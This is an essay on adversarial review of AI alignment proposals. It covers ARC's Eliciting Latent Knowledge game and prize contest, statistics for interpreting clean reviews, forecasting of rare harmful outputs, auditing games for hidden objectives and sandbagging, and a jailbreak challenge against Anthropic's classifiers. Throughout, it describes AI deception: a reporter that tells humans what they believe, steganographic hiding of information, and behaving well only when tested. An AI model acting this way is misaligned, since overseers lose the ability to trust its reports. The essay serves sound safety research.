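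Builders sometimes find a contradiction in a failure story. Christiano once considered a method that searches for a model of the world that people can understand and that also predicts the data well. In his failure story, the AI simulates the world atom by atom, reads the camera's data off the simulated atoms of the computer that stores it, and never works out how atoms relate to anything people care about. This was impossible, because the simulation would have to include the computer running it. He removed the contradiction by having the AI reason about parts of the world more roughly, but still with concepts that are strange to people, so the original difficulty remained. He concluded that something like this could happen and returned to improving or replacing the method.

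### What counts as a counterexample

The breaker has to argue that the AI gave a bad answer although it knew better. Christiano and colleagues break this down into three conditions:

- The AI understands the question. It is enough if the AI can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question about what the words mean.
- The answer is unambiguously wrong. The question should be about something concrete that people can easily understand, and the situation should be a clear example of it.
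- The AI knows that the answer is wrong. The usual sign of this is that it correctly predicts the visible effects of an event while denying that the event took place.

Suppose the SmartVault predicts that the camera will show a diamond because a convincing fake will be on the pedestal, but the reporter says the real diamond is still there. An AI that can predict what people say about diamonds and rooms understands the question. The real diamond is gone, so the answer is wrong, and the SmartVault's prediction depended on the swap.

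These conditions exclude many objections. If someone replaced the diamond's atoms one by one over many years, people could argue about whether it was still the same diamond, so the breaker should choose a quick swap instead. If the overseers think that flu comes from "miasma", or bad air, the breaker can't use the question of whether miasma was present at a party, because their idea of it is too vague for the question to have a clearly right answer. A reporter that answers honestly except in 2022, when it says "banana", is also excluded for most of the game, because ordinary techniques for discouraging needlessly odd solutions would probably deal with it.

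Neither side has to spell everything out. The builder usually starts with a rough idea, and the breaker tries to defeat every method based on it. If that is too hard, the builder adds details so the breaker has something more specific to attack. Each player must be able to be more precise on request, much as a mathematician may leave a proof informal if the missing steps could be filled in. If someone can't make a vague counterexample precise, the players have relied too much on intuition.

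There is no formal definition of what it means for an AI to know something. Christiano and colleagues write that until there is one, "the ultimate arbiter is human judgment". They found this tolerable in 2021 because every method they had considered failed in cases that were easy to judge. The lack of a definition would matter more if a method failed only in doubtful cases, though they would consider a method that good significant progress.

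### Why judge by the worst case

*Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* points out that the builder-breaker game also works with probabilities. If the builder claims only that a method will probably work, the two sides can argue about how likely a counterexample is, and a single improbable failure story doesn't have to rule the method out.

ARC chose the stricter version mainly because it feared there would be no time to recover from a mistake. A method that relies on people spotting an AI's tricks might work well until AI becomes better than people in some important area, and then fail very quickly. Researchers might get little warning, because the models available for earlier experiments would be too weak to show the problem. A method that works whatever the model learns would not depend on anyone noticing the problem in time.

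Worst-case research is also faster, because researchers can examine many methods on paper in the time it takes to build and test one. They can use very simple test cases, like the Bayesian networks, because a method has to work in those too. If a solution exists, requiring methods to work in the worst case also narrows the search by eliminating most candidates early.

The risk is that no method can meet the standard. Christiano estimated a 25% to 50% chance of finding one that did. For ELK alone, he gave perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution is possible, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year. He also thought there was about an even chance that theory would produce no big insights and only experiments would matter, so he wanted theoretical and experimental work to go on at the same time.

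### Two ways the game can end

The builder wins the whole game by producing a method that is precise enough to program and for which nobody can tell a failure story. The next step is to program it and test it. Christiano expects this practical work to take far more effort than the theory did. Only measurement can answer some questions. An argument on paper might show that the safe method needs no more than some limited multiple of the resources ordinary training uses, but it matters a great deal whether that multiple is 1.01 or 101. Experiments could also reveal failures that nobody had imagined. A method that passes is therefore ready for experiments, and the decision to use it on a powerful AI comes much later.

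The game can also end with a hard case, a simple situation where every method anyone can think of fails, which makes people doubt that the problem has a solution. Christiano counts this as a kind of victory too. Researchers could learn from a clear hard case which extra assumptions about the world a working method needs, and then check whether those assumptions hold.

At the end of 2021, Christiano and colleagues had a counterexample to every method they had considered, but no single counterexample that captured why the problem was hard. Some of their later proposals had dealt with the simplest version of the human simulator, and they were no longer sure there was a fundamental obstacle. They hoped to have either made significant progress towards a solution or understood the difficulty by the end of 2022.

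### How hard the reviewers have to try

The rule's users have put several limits on the effort it requires, though it sounds as if it has none. Christiano and colleagues want a method for which they can't think of any counterexample "despite trying hard". Instead of a proof of safety, Christiano expects convincing arguments and "some years of trying-and-failing" to find a plausible failure story. Neither phrase specifies how many people have to try or how good they have to be.

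A less obvious limit on the work that goes into each story came up in an online exchange between Christiano and Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher. Shah offered a failure story that seems to fit every method. Developers train a model to do some task, but overlook some circumstance when designing the training. The model learns a rule of thumb that works in all the circumstances they considered but fails in the one they overlooked. Then that circumstance arises, and the model does something unsafe.

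Shah couldn't say what circumstance the developers would miss, because if he could think of it, they presumably could too. He also didn't argue that the story was probable. But Christiano's standard required only some way to fill in the details consistent with everything he knew about the world, and the story seemed to meet it, since no group of developers can think of everything. If this story counts, no method can ever pass, and critics can be accused of making unfalsifiable objections.

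Christiano replied that he often starts from a story much like Shah's, then asks why that rule of thumb would lead the AI to kill people in that circumstance. He would first ask what kind of model the training had produced, why it did well in training and why it would become dangerous later. Then he would try to refute the story, for instance by showing that some harmless model would have done even better in training, so training would have produced that model instead. He can't test Shah's story this way until someone fills in the details.

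A failure story can't include every detail, because a model may have a billion parameters and nobody could specify them one by one. Christiano said he allows himself to press for more detail in any direction, but only "a bounded number of times" before he has to admit that the story seems plausible enough. He agreed that this takes discretion. Shah said he could not apply the method himself because he did not share the intuitions behind it. He meant this as a remark about his own abilities, not a judgment of the method.

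Ending the search for failure stories early favours the builder, because a bad method may pass when nobody has thought of the story that would show its flaw. The builder is at a disadvantage if reviewers stop questioning a story early, since a good method may then fail because of a story that makes no sense. Christiano's atom-by-atom simulation shows how easily this could happen. Had he stopped questioning the story just before noticing that the computer would have to simulate itself, he would have rejected the method because of something impossible. In that case the repaired story led to the same result, but a repair may not always be available.

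A record of such a review would therefore need to include both the effort spent looking for failure stories and the effort spent trying to refute the one that decided the outcome. "Three people looked for failure stories for a year" leaves out whether they spent ten minutes or ten days trying to refute that story.

### A contest with a list

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited the public to play the builder and used a different stopping rule. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 for methods that handled every counterexample ARC had described so far. A method could win without solving the problem, as long as the breaker would need a new counterexample to defeat it.

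ARC listed nine features that make a case hard, so a judge could go down the list and stop at the end. For example, translating the predictor's knowledge into human terms may take vastly more computation than simulating a person. Another feature is that after the AI has tampered with the camera, there may be no later action that would reveal the tampering, because the camera now shows a convincing simulation. An entry had to work in a world with all nine features at once, or show that some were impossible or inconsistent with each other.

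The list of counterexamples could grow during the contest. ARC gave between $1,000 and $5,000 each to four people who had made proposals before the contest began, and added the counterexamples to those proposals to the list. When several entrants had similar ideas, ARC could also post the idea with a counterexample in the public comments, and later entries had to address that counterexample too. Winning a prize therefore meant that a method had survived the counterexamples listed on a certain date, and a method that qualified in January might not qualify in February.

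That would be a strange way to choose a method for training a powerful AI, but the contest was mostly meant to find people ARC might hire, as *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* explains. Someone who can get past every known objection has understood the problem, even if an expert then quickly breaks the method.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 30 proposals from 25 people in the first round and awarded $70,000, according to its *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. By the end there were 197 proposals. ARC's *ELK prize results* lists 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, averaging about $7,800, and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Nobody won the $50,000 offered for a promising method that ARC had not considered or that took a new idea to break. Most entries explored approaches ARC had already thought about, and they resembled one another more than ARC had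 expected.

ARC then described new counterexamples to the prize-winning approaches. Sam Marks, who received the largest award of the first round, proposed exploiting the fact that a human simulator's answers can change abruptly. In a hypothetical series of thefts, the robber raises a screen in front of the camera that shows a film of the diamond still in place. The screen takes one second to go up in the first theft and half as long in each theft after that. By the tenth, it goes up between two frames of the video, so a viewer notices nothing. The human simulator reports the first nine thefts but reports no theft the tenth time. The direct translator answers much the same way each time, because the tenth theft hardly differs from the ninth. Training could therefore penalise reporters whose answers change sharply when the world has barely changed.

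To do this, the developers need to measure how much the world has changed, and the natural measure is the change in the predictor's internal state. ARC's counterexample is a predictor that stores its knowledge as sentences. Adding "not" to a sentence barely changes the predictor's state but completely changes the sentence's meaning. An honest reporter's answers would then change sharply too, and the penalty might be larger for the honest reporter than for the human simulator.

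The most popular approach was to reward the reporter for answers that help a second AI with some task, in the hope that honest answers would help most. But a reporter could tell people whatever they would believe while hiding information for the second AI in its choice of words. ARC thought this trick would practically always be available, so entries vulnerable to it received only an honourable mention. Other entrants blocked it by limiting the reporter to very short answers and checking them for consistency. To break those proposals, ARC had to assume that the reporter could hide its information in made-up details that nobody can check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. The entries that forced ARC to make this substantially more pessimistic assumption won prizes.

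The prizes therefore reflected how much more the breaker had to assume, somewhat as attack potential in product certification reflects the resources an attacker needs. But ARC had no table of points, so somebody had to judge whether an assumption was new or an old one reworded. Some entries failed because of counterexamples that were technically new but had the same structure as one in the 2021 report, which left it unclear whether those entries had earned a prize. ARC admitted to making many "fuzzy judgment calls" and to applying slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest. It was also unsure about one of its own counterexamples, to a method that compresses the predictor's state, because the cheating it describes might take too much computation to be feasible. This doubt did not hurt entrants under the contest's rules, but under the usual rule somebody would have had to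 decide whether the counterexample was plausible enough to reject the method.

### ARC's work since then

ARC has since moved to a goal that is easier to test. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) describes ELK as philosophically sensible but hard to turn into experiments on current models. *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes ARC's new goal, which is to estimate how a neural network behaves by analysing its structure, at least as accurately as running it on random inputs would for the same computing time. This would help most with rare disasters. If a catastrophe requires three independent faults, each with a probability of one in a million, its probability is one in 10^18. Estimating that by running the whole system would take around 10^18 trials, but someone who knew about the three faults could estimate each one separately with about three million trials in all.

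*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by the Alignment Research Center (ARC) researcher Mike Winer, explains the hope of training models to reduce such an estimate of catastrophic failure. ARC also has a new contest to improve on its estimation algorithms for randomly generated networks. Christiano, who returned to run ARC in 2026, gives it about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. In *Returning to ARC*, he calls the project a "specific and falsifiable technical bet" and thinks that if it fails, there is a significant chance of finding out within six to twelve months.

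## How much a review that finds nothing should change your mind

A review that finds nothing makes a serious flaw less likely, because that result is more common when there is no serious flaw to find. How much less likely depends on how probable a flaw was before the review and on the review's detection power, which is the probability that it finds a serious flaw if there is one. People can usually only guess at both numbers. Even so, rough estimates show why two weeks of review without a finding can be reassuring about a bank's website but nearly worthless as evidence that a new way of training AI is safe.

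### Bayes' rule

Suppose that half of all systems have a serious flaw, and that a review has a detection power of 0.8. Out of 100 systems, 50 have a flaw, and the reviewers find it in 40 of them and miss it in 10. Those 10 pass the review, along with the 50 sound systems. Of the 60 systems that pass, 10 are flawed, so a clean result lowers the chance that a system has a serious flaw from 0.5 to 10/60, or about 0.17.

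If 90 of the 100 systems have a flaw, the same reviewers, working just as hard, find it in 72 and miss it in 18. The 10 sound systems also pass, so the chance that a system has a flaw after a clean review is 18/28, or 0.64.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answers. If *q* is the chance of a serious flaw before the review and *d* is the detection power, the chance after a clean result is

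*q*(1 − *d*) / (*q*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *q*)

The numerator is the chance that there is a flaw and the reviewers miss it. The denominator is that chance plus the chance that there is no flaw, in which case the reviewers find nothing.

| Detection power *d* | Chance of a flaw after a clean result, if it was 0.1 before | If it was 0.5 before | If it was 0.9 before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.44 | 0.88 |
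| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.82 |
| 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.64 |
| 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.31 |

Alignment proposals belong towards the right of the table. At the end of 2021, Christiano and colleagues had a counterexample to every method they had considered. If that record is a guide to the next method, a reasonable starting estimate of the chance that it has a flaw is 0.9 or higher. With a starting estimate of 0.95, a clean review with a detection power of 0.8 lowers that chance only to 0.79.

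Detection power also varies with the kind of flaw. The bank's testers might have a 0.9 chance of noticing a badly configured login page but a 0.1 chance of noticing a subtle error in how the site generates its keys. A single figure for the whole review is an average over the flaws somebody expects, so it can be badly off if the real flaw is an unexpected kind.

The formula also leaves out mistaken rejections. Suppose the reviewers wrongly reject half of the sound systems, perhaps because of failure stories that make no sense. Then 25 of the 50 sound systems pass, along with the 10 flawed ones the reviewers missed, and the chance that a system that passed is flawed is 10/35, or 0.29 instead of 0.17. Overeager reviewers therefore make their passes less informative as well as their rejections. Reviewers who reject four systems in five regardless of quality provide no information either way.

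### Flaws that reviewers cannot conceive of

Reviewers working under an exhaustion-based rule have plenty of time, so they may eventually find every flaw they can think of. But there may also be flaws they can't think of. In the game about the vault and the diamond, for example, the AI might attack the camera through a property of transistors that no human knows about.

If 40% of the possible flaws are ones the reviewers cannot conceive of, their detection power cannot rise above 0.6, however long they work. Given 50 flawed and 50 sound proposals, reviewers at that limit would pass 20 of the flawed ones and all the sound ones, so a proposal that passes would have a 20/70, or 0.29, chance of being flawed. A short review with a detection power of 0.5 would already have lowered that chance to 0.33, so years of further work would lower it only from 0.33 to 0.29. If the chance of a flaw was 0.9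 before the review, unlimited effort that found nothing would lower it only to 0.78.

The 40% figure is only an illustration. Nobody knows the real share, and reviewers can't learn it by asking themselves what they have failed to think of.

Bringing in more reviewers helps if they think differently. Engineers ran into a similar problem when they had several teams write the same program separately, hoping the versions would fail on different inputs, so that the correct ones could outvote the faulty ones. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reports that this made programs more reliable, but by much less than if the versions had failed independently. Some inputs are difficult for everyone, so when one version fails, the others are more likely to fail too.

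When some flaws are harder to find than others, two reviews can miss more than their average detection power suggests. Two independent reviews, each with a detection power of 0.8 for every flaw, would miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of flaws. But if half of all flaws are easy enough that every reviewer finds them, and each reviewer has a 0.6 chance of finding any of the hard ones, the average is still 0.8, but two reviews miss 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the hard half, or 8% of all flaws.

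### What a failed search is evidence of

Scientists sometimes trust a theory partly because nobody has found a rival, even though they have little or no direct evidence for it. String theory is the usual example. *The No Alternatives Argument* (Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger, 2014) works out when this reasoning is sound.

Dawid and colleagues base their argument on the unknown number of rival theories that fit the existing data. If there are few, scientists are more likely to search for a rival and fail to find one, and the theory they already have is more likely to be the right one. A failed search therefore raises the probability that there are few rivals, and with it the probability that the theory will agree with all past and future observations. They prove that this holds under fairly weak assumptions, even for someone who thinks there may be infinitely many rivals, as long as that person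 isn't certain of it.

In an adversarial review, failure stories take the place of rival theories. Reviewers are more likely to search and find nothing if a proposal has few or no real failures, so an exhaustion-based pass is at least some evidence in the proposal's favour.

A search can also fail because the problem was too hard for the people searching. Dawid and colleagues include the problem's difficulty in their model and show that a failed search can confirm that the problem is very difficult, possibly more strongly than it confirms the theory.

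Suppose a proposal has a 0.1 chance of being sound. Any flaws are equally likely to be easy to find, with a detection power of 0.9 for the reviewers, or hard to find, with a detection power of 0.1. After a clean result, the chance that the proposal is sound rises from 0.10 to 0.18, while the chance that any flaws would be hard to find rises from 0.50 to 0.83. The reviewers have learned much more about their own limits than about the proposal. A second clean result from equally able reviewers raises the chance of soundness only to 0.21, because the proposal most likely has flaws that such reviewers rarely find.

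How much a failed search should change your mind depends on what you already believed about the number of alternatives. The philosopher Tushar Menon objected that the no alternatives argument has a significant effect only if those beliefs are tuned in an implausible way. Dawid replied in *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?* that the necessary beliefs are plausible in a successful research field. Dawid and colleagues had already suggested that such beliefs could come from a research programme's record. If its earlier theories kept making correct predictions, they probably had few alternatives, and the next theory may also have few.

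Worst-case alignment research has no such record, because nobody has yet built a method that passed review and observed how it performed on a powerful AI. Even a good record would provide only limited assurance. Littlewood and Strigini consider a software development method that has succeeded in all *n* of its previous uses. For someone with no other information, the chance that it succeeds next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes in ten uses, that chance is 11/12, which leaves a 1 in 12 chance that the next product falls short.

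### Planted flaws and overlapping finds

The people who commission a review can measure its detection power instead of guessing it. They plant some flaws, don't tell the reviewers where they are, and count how many the reviewers find. If the reviewers find 16 of 20 planted flaws, their detection power is about 0.8. If they also find 8 real flaws, there were probably about 10 real ones, which would leave about 2 unfound.

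Twenty seeded flaws give only a rough measurement of a review's detection power. If the review finds 16 of them, its true detection power could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.56 to 0.94. If a system had a 0.5 chance of a serious flaw before the review, a clean result would lower that chance to somewhere between 0.06 and 0.31.

The method works only if real flaws are as easy to find as seeded ones. In ordinary software, someone can at least plant copies of old bugs from the same program. In an alignment review, whoever plants a flaw must first think of it, so seeding can't measure how well reviewers find flaws that nobody can think of. Reviewers who find all 20 seeded flaws may still have the 40% blind spot.

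Another method compares the lists of two reviewers who work separately. Suppose one finds 12 flaws, the other finds 10, and 6 flaws are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first one's flaws, so presumably found about half of all the flaws. If those 10 flaws are about half, the total is about 20. Together the reviewers found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16, so about 4 are left.

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching and marking some, releasing them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in the next catch. The same method can estimate the number of flaws in a system from the overlap between two reviewers' lists. It assumes that the two samples are independent, and reviewers' lists usually aren't. Suppose a system has 10 obvious flaws, which both reviewers find, and 20 obscure ones, of which each reviewer finds a different 2. Each list has 12 flaws and 10 are on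 both, so the estimated total is 12 × 12 / 10, or about 14. The reviewers have found 14 different flaws between them, so they would conclude that they are done, even though 16 remain.

Alignment reviewers are especially likely to make this error if they have read the same papers and learned the same examples. Most of the proposals in ARC's contest were more alike than ARC had expected, and critics with the same background may well think alike too.

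The fish-counting method also requires someone to decide when two findings are the same flaw. In automated software tests, it is often unclear whether two crashes have the same cause. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) gives this and the lack of independence as reasons the method does not work for those tests. ARC had the same difficulty with counterexamples that were technically new but had the structure of an old one. If neither reviewer finds anything, there is no overlap to count, so the method cannot help interpret a clean result.

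### The rule of three

After *n* independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. For 300 trials, that is 1%. For the 520 clean prompts in the first section, the rule gives an upper bound of 0.58% on the rate of harmful answers, close to the exact figure of 0.57%.

The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which *n* tests have a 5% chance of finding no failures. That chance is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For small *p*, it is close to *e*^(−*pn*), which equals 5% when *pn* is almost exactly 3, so the bound is about 3/*n*. If the true failure rate were higher than 3/*n*, the chance of finding no failures would be less than 5%.

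For a review that finds nothing to be good evidence of safety, its trials have to be independent and resemble real use, and somebody has to recognise any failure. Red-teaming often breaks the first two conditions. Testers may learn little more from three hundred rewordings of one trick than from a single attempt. Attackers also don't pick their prompts at random. If only one prompt in a trillion gets past a safeguard, random trials will almost never find it, but once somebody posts it online, thousands of people can use it the same evening.

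A proposal on paper has not been through any trials. If the builder has refuted ten failure stories, those stories are not a random sample of the situations a future AI will face, so dividing 3 by the number of stories would not give a meaningful bound on the AI's failure rate.

### Why testing cannot show very high reliability

Some systems must fail so rarely that no feasible number of trials could show that they meet the requirement. Littlewood and Strigini discuss a requirement that civil aircraft have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion (10^9) hours of operation. Even at that rate, the probability of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years is about 0.1, and each plane has many critical systems.

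If a person with no prior opinion about a program sees it run for *t*₀ hours without failing, they should put the chance of it running another *t* hours without failing at *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 is one in two, and the chance of another 10,000 is one in eleven. To have an even chance of a billion hours without failure, the person would need to have seen a billion already, or about 114,000 years.

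Christiano hopes for "some years of trying-and-failing" to find a failure story. By the same formula, if critics found failures at a constant rate that nobody knew beforehand, three years without one would give only even odds of getting through the next three. In practice the rate isn't constant, since critics may use up the obvious ideas early, or a new discovery may suggest a dozen at once. But a critic who wants much better odds needs some other reason to trust the method.

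That reason would have to be strong. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, someone wants an even chance that a program will run for a million hours but is prepared to test it for only a thousand. This person essentially has to believe the conclusion before the test begins.

In the same year, Butler and Finelli of NASA reached a similar result using a different method in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. Testing one copy would take an average of 1.14 million years to produce a single failure, and testing 10,000 copies in parallel would take 114 years.

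Repairing flaws as they appear does not avoid this problem, because the frequent ones show up first. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from tests of a command and control system, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. In some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and the only way to be confident that it hasn't seems to be another long stretch of running without a failure.

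*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that IEC 61508, an international safety standard, highly recommends statistical testing for software at its most demanding safety level, yet elsewhere recognises how difficult it is to demonstrate very high reliability that way. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the UK's nuclear guidelines in the early 1990s instead barred designers from ever assuming that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so designers had to make the plant safe by other means as well.

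Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that can be tested much faster than they run in real use. If a system received only one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough. Language models have some of this advantage, since developers can run many copies at once. By the rule of three, supporting the claim that a model gives a harmful answer less than once in a billion queries takes three billion trials without a harmful answer. People already send popular models billions of queries a day.

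But a person or an automated judge would have to assess those three billion answers. If an automated judge wrongly flagged only one in 10,000, people would have to check 300,000 harmless answers by hand.

### Estimating the chance of a new discovery

Software testers often use fuzzing, which runs a program on enormous numbers of generated inputs and checks for crashes. When a fuzzer has run for a week and found nothing, testers must decide whether to continue. They can estimate the residual risk, which is the probability that the next input will trigger an undiscovered bug.

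Even when the fuzzer finds no bug, the estimate can use other things it found, such as which parts of the program each input reached. The method goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who credited it to Alan Turing. Suppose each of 10,000 inputs reached one part of the program, and 20 of those parts were reached only once. If any one of the inputs had come last, it would have reached a new part only if it was one of the 20 inputs that reached those parts. The next input therefore has about a 20/10,000, or 0.2%, chance of reaching somewhere new. Triggering an unknown bug also counts as something new, so the residual risk should be no higher than 0.2%.

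A single input can reach many parts of a program at once, which can distort the estimate. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives the example of a program with a long branch that inputs rarely enter. After 99 inputs, 4 parts have come up exactly once, so the estimate is 0.04. The 100th input enters the long branch and reaches about a thousand new parts. The estimate jumps to 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. The paper instead counts the inputs that reached at least one part no other input reached. Only 3 of the 100 inputs did, so the estimate becomes 0.03. On eight real programs, a tester who used the older method to decide when to stop would have wasted about seven times as much time as one who used the new method.

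Underestimating the remaining risk is more dangerous than wasting time on further review. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* that the standard estimates are substantially too low when the fuzzer uses its earlier results to choose more promising inputs. The chance of hitting a particular bug then rises during the search, and the early results don't reflect that. In a campaign described in *STADS* (2018), the paper that introduced this approach to software testing, the bias shrank as the fuzzer ran for longer. Human red-teamers also learn as they go, for example by trying variations of a jailbreak that half works.

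It also matters who produces the inputs. *Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) points out that a fuzzer's estimate describes what the fuzzer will find, and users do different things. Ten defects in an obscure menu affect fewer people than one on the sign-in screen. The paper applies the same calculation to reports from people who try out a product before release, so the result is the chance that the next user meets an unknown defect.

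Their upper bound holds only on average. In their simulation with 20 equally common bugs and 25 reports, the bound averaged 0.293 and the true risk 0.277, but the bound was at least as high as the true risk in only 53% of runs. A developer who relies on one small trial therefore has a nearly even chance of underestimating the risk.

*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) interprets the residual risk as the probability that an attacker finds something the assessor missed, if the attacker has similar or fewer resources and a tool no more efficient than the assessor's. It proposes that security certificates set a threshold for this risk and state the conditions under which the figure holds.

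An exhaustion-based review could use the method to estimate how close it is to exhaustion. Suppose 40 people each write down the first failure story they can think of for a proposal, and 12 of them write a story that nobody else wrote. The chance that a 41st person has a new story is then about 12/40, or 30%, so stopping would be premature. If every story came from several people, the group would be near the end of its ideas.

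The estimate works only if the 40 people don't see each other's answers. In a public comment thread, people avoid repeating what others have posted, so nearly every story looks unique and the estimate comes out too high. The 41st person must also be similar to the first 40, because the estimate can't predict what an outsider with different training would come up with. It also doesn't account for how serious each story is.

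### Forecasting rare failures of language models

Until recently, people testing a language model usually asked each question once and noted whether the answer was harmful. Asking once can miss harmful answers because the model's output is partly random, so it may refuse a request 99 times and comply on the hundredth.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five small open models, without any jailbreak. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when sampled once per request, and at least one harmful answer to 74% when sampled 10,000 times per request. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Taking more samples can also change which of two models looks safer.

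Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use near misses to predict failures that nobody has seen. For each test query, they estimate the probability that the model does the harmful thing. Most of these probabilities are tiny, but a few are higher than the rest. The researchers take the ten highest, convert them to a scale on which the extreme values should lie roughly on a straight line, and extend the line to predict the highest probability in a much larger set of queries.

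"Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors" used 900 queries to forecast the risk from 90,000. Of the forecasts about misuse, such as requests for instructions for making dangerous chemicals, 86% came within a factor of ten of the true risk. Forecasts of the single worst query were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but the rule of three would have given the same bound for any 900 clean answers, however close the model came to failing.

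The forecasts depend on later queries coming from the same source as the test queries, and on attackers not adapting to the model. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may adapt. They checked their forecasts only for deployments up to a thousand times larger than the test, but real ones can be millions of times larger. Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewording of a query can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording may be useless for another.

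Angell and colleagues estimate the probability of rare harmful answers by sampling from an unsafe version of the model, which they make by altering its internal activity. If the unsafe version gives a certain harmful answer one time in ten and the original gives it one time in 10,000, they count each occurrence as a thousandth of a failure. This technique, called importance sampling, needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than querying the original model repeatedly, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

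However, the unsafe version must fail in the same ways as the original. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that the estimate can become wildly unstable or collapse if the unsafe version rarely produces a kind of failure that the original does produce. As with seeded flaws, researchers have to know roughly what a failure looks like to make it more common. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) avoid the unsafe version by sampling only from the original model and repeatedly shifting their effort towards half-written answers that seem to be heading for a failure. They too must be able to recognise the signs of one.

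*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) deals with still rarer events, with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and breaks each into a series of more likely steps. It also proposes a way to score such estimates, which matters because estimates of one in a million and one in a billion look equally good after a thousand clean trials.

### Systems that behave differently under test

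All of these methods work only if the system behaves the same way in tests as in use. A capable AI might be able to tell when it is being tested. If it behaved well whenever it recognised a test, three million clean trials would show that it fails less than once in a million tests, but would put no upper bound on its failure rate in use.

The human simulator in the vault example causes the same difficulty without recognising that it is being tested. It would correctly answer every question whose answer people can check, so its estimated failure rate would keep falling towards zero.

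If a flaw never shows up in tests, testing has no chance of detecting it, whatever the budget. For example, a system might have a 0.4 chance of an ordinary flaw, a 0.1 chance of one that never shows up in tests, and a 0.5 chance of being sound. If perfect testing finds nothing, it rules out the ordinary flaw, and by Bayes' rule the probability of the other flaw rises from 0.1 to 0.1/0.6, or about 0.17. To lower that probability, reviewers need another kind of evidence, such as an examination of the system's internal workings, and some reason to think they would recognise the flaw there. Researchers have begun to test this ability in auditing experiments on models with deliberately hidden flaws.

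## What happened later to systems that had passed review

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues hid a flaw in a language model and asked four teams to find it. The teams didn't know what the flaw was or how the model had been trained. AI developers often train a model using a second program, called a reward model, that scores its answers. The researchers taught their model about a list of mistakes that reward models supposedly make, such as giving high scores to recipes with chocolate in them, and trained it to exploit some of them. The model ended up with the hidden objective of getting high scores from reward models, and it added chocolate to recipes where chocolate didn't belong.

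Four teams had three days to find the model's hidden objective. The three that could examine its internal workings and training data all found it. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model, as a customer would, and didn't find it. A developer who had hired only the fourth team would have received a clean result for a badly flawed model.

Four teams are too few to measure how reliably auditors would find the flaw. Three successes out of three are compatible with a true success rate as low as 37%, and the fourth team may have failed because it lacked skill as well as access. The flaw was also unusually easy to look up because the training data included documents that described the reward models' supposed mistakes, and a real hidden objective might not be documented this way.

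*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) reports a harder game. One team altered five models so that some of them did worse on tests than they could, which is called sandbagging, and another team tried to identify them. The second team could not do so reliably, partly because a capable model can convincingly imitate a weaker one. Although these reviewers knew exactly what kind of flaw to look for, their approval would have been weak evidence that a model did not have it.

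In ordinary reviews nobody has the answer sheet. People learn that a clean result was misleading only if somebody searches again and succeeds.

### Filters against jailbreaks

Anthropic guards some of its Claude models with Constitutional Classifiers, programs that read users' messages and the model's answers and block anything that looks like help with weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how the researchers invited 405 people to break a prototype, for rewards of up to $15,000. They had to find a single technique that would make the model answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

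According to Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 183 people actively took part over two months. Nobody got all ten questions answered with even half the detail an unguarded model would give, and nobody got more than six answered in about as much detail as that model would give.

Anthropic gave the effort as more than 3,000 hours, a cautious figure. The researchers' average estimate from usage logs was 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Even people who carefully record the effort in a review may know it only to within a factor of about two.

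A programming error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens, or word fragments, after the filter had flagged an answer, which made one report look like a success at first. Sharma and colleagues did not count this against the filters, though a real attacker could have exploited the error regardless of which part of the system was at fault.

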